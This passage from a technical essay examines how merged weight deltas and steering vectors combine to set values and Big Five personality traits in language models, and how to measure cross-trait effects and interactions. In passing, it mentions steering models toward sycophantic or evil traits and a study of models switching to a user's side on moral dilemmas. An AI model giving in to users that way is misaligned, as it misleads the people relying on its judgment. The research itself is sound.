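With the shorter training run, plain addition produces a model that randomly answers "Probably" to about a quarter of such users and "Nobody" to the rest. TIES deletes the honesty entry because it is smaller. The longer run reverses both outcomes, although nothing about the family has changed. DARE doesn't weigh the values either, since it drops entries at random. Even RESM relies on size, since it weights each model in each layer by the total of its unusually large changes.

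Now suppose the user adds that their mother has the same symptoms today. A thoughtful person would put the truth first, because another delay could kill her. A merge rule can't set priorities case by case, because it determines which changes to keep before anyone sends a message. The merged model may still answer the two messages differently, because a delta's effect depends on the input.

Often a third reply respects both values, such as "Going sooner might have helped, but you couldn't have known how ill he was." Adding the deltas would favour this reply if both training runs had raised its score. Separate training doesn't ensure that, since the honesty data may not include any grieving users. Joint training could include examples of how to handle this kind of conflict.

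### Reversing and chaining preferences

A delta can also store the ordering itself. Agarwal and Choudhury trained LoRA adapters for small Llama models to prefer one principle over another in two-option dilemmas about honesty, justice and autonomy. They first tried to reverse a preference by subtracting its whole delta, but the resulting output was garbage, probably because the delta also contained the ability to answer in the required format.

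They estimated this shared component by averaging two deltas with opposite preferences, so that the preferences roughly cancelled. They then removed it from the delta they wanted to reverse, subtracted only what remained, and added some of the shared component back. The reversed models reached at least 80% of the accuracy of directly trained models at 1 billion parameters and at least 85% at 3 billion.

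Chaining preferences failed. A model that puts honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should put honesty above autonomy, but combining the first two deltas gave nearly random choices, even after a search for the best coefficients. If each principle had its own vector (h, j and a) and each preference were a difference between two of them, chaining would work automatically:

(h − j) + (j − a) = h − a

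For perpendicular vectors of equal length, the two differences on the left would have a cosine similarity of −0.5. Agarwal and Choudhury instead found that the preference deltas were nearly perpendicular, and concluded that the preferences don't form a fully linear system. The angles are weak evidence for this unless the adapters shared a random starting point. The random choices are stronger evidence that the models had learned a separate rule for each pair instead of a general ranking. If that holds for larger models, a developer would need a delta for every pair of values, or three deltas for three values and 45 for Schwartz's ten.

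## How to tell whether merged traits remain distinct

Sun and colleagues checked whether each trait in a merge followed its own coefficient, and Bhandari and colleagues checked whether steering one trait moved the others. Each test can miss a failure that the other would catch. Traits in a merged model are distinct if each delta moves its own trait by a useful amount and leaves the others nearly unchanged, even when other deltas are present. Researchers should set numerical thresholds for "useful" and "nearly unchanged" before they score any models. For example, they might require a change of at least one point on the five-point scale for the intended trait and at most 0.3 for any other.

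Distinct traits can still be correlated. Extraversion and agreeableness correlate at 0.31 in the Chinese sample. If scores follow a bell curve, about 20% of people are above average in extraversion and below average in agreeableness, compared with 25% if the traits were unrelated. A model that is usually both outgoing and kind may therefore have distinct traits, unless it cannot be outgoing without being kind. The most informative profiles to test go against the usual pattern, such as high extraversion with low agreeableness.

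### Reading a table of effects

The first step is to add each delta to the base model alone and score the result on all five traits. In this invented example, each row gives the changes that one delta causes:

| Delta added | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| High conscientiousness | 0.0 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
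| High extraversion | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Low agreeableness | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| High neuroticism | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

The diagonal, from +1.0 at the top left to +1.0 at the bottom right, shows the intended effects, and all five are large enough. Of the 20 cross-trait effects in the other cells, two exceed the limit of 0.3, both between extraversion and neuroticism. Each column shows how all the deltas affect one trait. In the extraversion column, the high-neuroticism delta lowers the trait by 0.5, which would cancel much of the extraversion delta's effect if the two were merged.

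If the effects add and grow in proportion to the coefficients, a developer can correct for this. To raise extraversion by 1.2 and leave neuroticism alone, the two coefficients a and b must satisfy

1.2a − 0.5b = 1.2 and −0.4a + 1.0b = 0

The solution is a = 1.2 and b = 0.48. The correction uses up some of the total coefficient that a model can tolerate, and it may disturb the other three traits unless the developer solves for all five at once. Still, arithmetic can remove a cross-trait effect that stays the same in every merge, while one that changes with the other deltas is harder to correct.

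### The interaction between two deltas

To find out whether effects change, one needs a model with both deltas. Write s(A) for a trait score with delta A added, s(B) for the score with B, s(A + B) for the score with both, and s(0) for the base model's score. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

I = [s(A + B) − s(0)] − [s(A) − s(0)] − [s(B) − s(0)] = s(A + B) − s(A) − s(B) + s(0)

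Here is the example continued for the outgoing but disagreeable profile:

| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| High-extraversion delta | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Low-agreeableness delta | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Both, if effects add | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Both, observed | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Interaction | −0.2 | +0.7 |

Combining the deltas leaves the extraversion effect almost unchanged, but agreeableness falls much less than expected. The low-agreeableness delta lowers agreeableness by 1.3 without the extraversion delta, but by only 0.6 with it, from 3.7 to 3.1. This could not have been predicted from the table of single effects, since the extraversion delta alone hardly changes agreeableness.

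Each interaction combines four average scores. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.1, the interaction has a standard error of 0.2, so the −0.2 for extraversion could be chance, but the +0.7 is very unlikely to be. The limits of the scale can also create an apparent interaction. If the base model scores 4.2 on a scale that ends at 5 and two deltas each add 0.6, the predicted score is 5.4, so the observed score must fall at least 0.4 short even if the deltas don't interact. Smaller coefficients or a less extreme starting score avoid this.

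### Constructive, dominant and destructive pairs

The largest survey of trait pairs, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used steering vectors, which change activations rather than weights. It covers all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, where the traits include the Big Five, sarcastic, sycophantic and evil. The researchers added both vectors at the highest strength they had tested and compared each trait's score, from 0 to 100, with its best score when its vector was used alone. A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points. It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20, and destructive if both lose more than 20.

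| Traits the model already shows without steering | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Neither | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

A little over a third of the pairs therefore kept both traits. The rules leave some cases unclear. For example, a pair whose scores fall from 95 to 60 and from 90 to 30 counts as both dominant and destructive.

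The classes also mix up cross-trait effects with interactions. Rearranging the formula for I gives the change that a second vector B causes in the first trait:

s(A + B) − s(A) = [s(B) − s(0)] + I

A sombre vector that lowers humour on its own could make a humorous model less funny without any interaction between the two traits, and the study would still record a loss. A trait that the model shows without steering can score above 50 even if its vector has stopped working, so the "constructive" label is easy to reach for such traits. The labels also depend only on the two steered traits, so a pair labelled constructive may have changed a third trait.

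The 40 destructive pairs may partly result from adding the vectors at too high a strength. They include angry with evil, two traits that hardly conflict in meaning. Vectors in the destructive pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with −0.02 in the dominant pairs, and similar vectors add up to a longer combined vector. Repeating the pairs at half strength would show whether the traits conflict or the combined vector was too strong. The study ran each pair only once, so pairs near a cutoff could change class in a second run.

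### The 32 profiles as an experiment

Testing deltas two at a time leaves out what happens when all five are present. The 32 combinations of high and low poles form what statisticians call a factorial design, in which every setting of each factor occurs with every setting of the others. Let x be +1 for a high-pole delta and −1 for a low-pole delta. At a fixed merge coefficient, one can write any trait score as

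s = m + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + higher-order terms

The average score is m. The five b's with one subscript are the effects of the five choices of pole, and the ten with two subscripts are the interactions between pairs. Another 16 terms cover combinations of three or more deltas. The estimated effect of extraversion on agreeableness is the average agreeableness of the 16 high-extraversion models minus that of the 16 low-extraversion models, divided by two. The other traits are high and low equally often in both groups, so their additive effects cancel. The estimated interaction for a pair is the average, over all 32 models, of each model's score multiplied by xᵢxⱼ.

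Doing this for all five scores gives 25 single effects, which fill a complete effect table, and 50 pair interactions. Every estimate uses all 32 models, so the standard error of the difference between high and low is a quarter of what it would be if we compared just two models.

An average correlation between coefficient and score is much less informative than the factorial analysis, which distinguishes scoring noise from the effects of other deltas. At a fixed coefficient strength, a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variation in a trait's score unexplained. That variation could be harmless scoring noise, or it could come from two other deltas that each move the trait 94% as much as its own delta does.

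Correlations also ignore the size of a change. Cho and colleagues moved one target trait at a time from 0 to 100 and kept the other four at 50. With DPG, which generates an adapter from a profile, Llama's trait scores correlated with the target at 0.74. But on random profiles, where all five targets varied, DPG did hardly better than always answering with the midpoint would. DPG may move each trait far too little, or it may move a trait properly only when the others stay neutral.

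A stricter measure is the share of profiles in which all five traits score above or below the base model as intended. If each trait does so 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five do so in only about 33% of profiles.

The design compares high poles with low poles and never with the absence of a delta, so any effect that both poles share, such as making the model chattier, is included in m and can't be separated out. Adding the base model and the ten single-delta models fixes this and brings the total to 43 models. Sun and colleagues have already made all of these models at four coefficients, so the analysis may need only their stored scores.

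### Setting all five traits by prompt

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used the same 32 profiles with prompts instead of deltas. Each prompt combined a short biography with adjectives such as "extremely talkative" or "extremely unkind". With 50 biographies, this made 1,600 prompts per model, and the model answered a 300-item questionnaire under each one. In a separate experiment, they set one trait at a time and left the other four out of the prompt. The table gives the gap between the median scores for "extremely high" and "extremely low", averaged over the five traits, where the largest possible gap is 4:

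| Model | One trait at a time | All five together | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 | 40% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 | 63% |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 | 71% |

Every model lost control of its traits when it had to show five at once, even though none of them had merged weights. A similar loss in a merged model therefore does not by itself prove that the deltas interfere. These models are older, and since the larger ones lost less control, current models may do better.

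Simple cross-trait effects are unlikely to have caused the loss, because they roughly cancel in a balanced design. The limits of the scale may explain some of it. When the prompt asked only for extremely low agreeableness, GPT-4o's median agreeableness was 1.07, so the other traits could raise it but hardly lower it. With all five traits in the prompt, it rose to 1.88. But Flan-PaLM 8B's scores had plenty of room to move in both directions, and it had the largest loss, so the instructions must also have interfered with each other in some way.

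In the one-trait experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues also looked at the traits that the prompt didn't target. In one 62-billion-parameter model from the Flan-PaLM family, the median openness score stayed near 3.00 whichever other trait they set. Conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted most, though less than when the prompt targeted them. For the five-trait profiles, they report only how far each trait moved in response to its own instruction, but they released the scores, so other researchers could work out the cross-trait effects and interactions. The peer-reviewed version is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

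### Whether the scores measure different traits

All these calculations assume that an extraversion score measures extraversion. Psychologists say a test has discriminant validity if its scores are sufficiently unrelated to measures of other things. If an extraversion scale and an agreeableness scale both mostly measure how pleasant someone seems, their scores will rise and fall together even if the traits are distinct.

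The standard check is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. To build it, researchers measure several traits by at least two methods and correlate every measure with every other. If the traits are distinct, extraversion measured by one method should correlate more strongly with extraversion measured by the other method than with any other trait.

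Serapio-García and colleagues did this with two questionnaires, the 300-item one and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They gave both to each model under 1,250 combinations of biography and wording, and required the same-trait correlations to exceed the others by at least 0.40 on average:

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
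| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 70B, no chat training | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on different traits were closely related, even though its two questionnaires agreed closely with each other. If a merged model is scored this way, an apparent cross-trait effect might come from the test rather than the merge. The 0.42 for GPT-4o is less worrying, since the average absolute correlation between traits in the Chinese sample is 0.33.

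### Errors from the judge and the questionnaire

Two questionnaires are similar methods and can share the same faults. Studies of merged models have another possible source of shared error, the judge model that scores free answers. People tend to rate someone they like highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect, and a judge model could do the same. Given a warm, lively answer about a weekend with friends, it might score extraversion and agreeableness high, then raise conscientiousness too, although the answer contains nothing about work or planning.

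Suppose each score is the sum of the trait, with variance 1, and the judge's general impression, with variance v. Let two traits correlate at ρ, and let the second method have an unrelated general impression of the same size. The expected correlations are

- same trait, different methods: 1/(1 + v)
- different traits, same method: (ρ + v)/(1 + v)
- different traits, different methods: ρ/(1 + v)

With ρ = 0.3 and v = 0.5, these come to 0.67, 0.53 and 0.20. Researchers using only one method would see 0.53 and conclude that the traits overlap heavily. A second method would let them divide 0.20 by 0.67 and recover the true value of 0.3. The correction fails if both methods use the same judge, because the general impression is then the same in both.

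One can also test the judge directly by having human writers produce answers that differ in only one trait and having the judge score them on all five. This gives an effect table for the judge alone, and any large cross-trait effects in it should not count against the deltas. Comparing two judges is a weaker check, since they may have the same bias. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* compared its judge, gpt-oss-20b, with GPT-4.1-mini on three traits and found similar responses to steering. That supports the scores for each trait, but it does not test whether a judge's impression of one trait affects its score for another.

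Questionnaire results can mislead because models may have seen the items during training. A model that has learned to associate "is talkative" with other extraversion items could answer them all consistently for that reason alone. The traits would then look separate on the questionnaire even if they blurred in conversation. Keeping a questionnaire out of fine-tuning, as Cho and colleagues did with two, doesn't prevent this if the base model was already trained on it.

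The format of a question matters as well. When Cho and colleagues asked for a single digit, DPG's correlation in Llama was 0.20 instead of the 0.74 it reached with conversational wording. Ma and colleagues show an example in which two statements with the same meaning receive different neuroticism ratings, and they propose reading the trait from the activations instead. They record average activations under prompts for the high pole, the low pole and a neutral manner. If v_p runs from the low-pole average to the high-pole average, and v_n from the low-pole average to the neutral one, the model's score is

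score = s_low + c(s_high − s_low), where c = (v_n · v_p)/(v_p · v_p)

and s_low and s_high are a judge's scores for answers at the two poles. This varied less with wording than questionnaires did. For telling traits apart, though, it brings back the problem of overlapping vectors. If the vectors for extraversion and agreeableness have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.25, moving the activations one full length along the agreeableness vector raises c for extraversion by 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, even if the replies sound no more outgoing. A measure can be very stable and still confuse two traits.

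### Self-reports and behaviour

A merged model could pass every test so far by describing itself well. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared what 12 chat models reported about themselves with what they did in tasks borrowed from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched to the user's side. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in that direction.

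Prompting the models to be agreeable strongly changed their self-reports but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in on moral dilemmas. This may not matter to a developer who wants a kind model, since a model can be kind without giving in. But it means that a shift on the questionnaire is poor evidence of a shift in decisions.

Han and colleagues also report that a persona with strong self-control lowered self-reported agreeableness and openness, which would be a cross-trait effect, but their analysis doesn't quite show this. They used all six self-reported scores together to predict whether the persona was active, and agreeableness received a negative weight. That weight applies when the other five scores are equal, so the persona could have left average agreeableness unchanged or even raised it. Comparing average scores with and without the persona, as in the effect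 table, would show whether either trait fell.

A model's writing matches its self-reports much more closely than its decisions do. Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts under the prompts from their one-trait experiment, and a separate program trained on real posts estimated the writer's personality. The correlation between these estimates and the questionnaire scores averaged 0.67, compared with 0.38 in people. The adjectives in the prompt probably shaped both the posts and the answers, which would raise the correlation.

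Both studies changed prompts, not weights, and a delta may affect decisions more or less than a prompt does. A suitable test would use situations where two traits affect separate choices. For example, a merged model could be planning a company party when a rival team asks to come and demands an apology for an old dispute. High extraversion should make the model more likely to invite them, and low agreeableness should make it less likely to apologise. If the two deltas remain distinct, the model with both should invite the team and not apologise.
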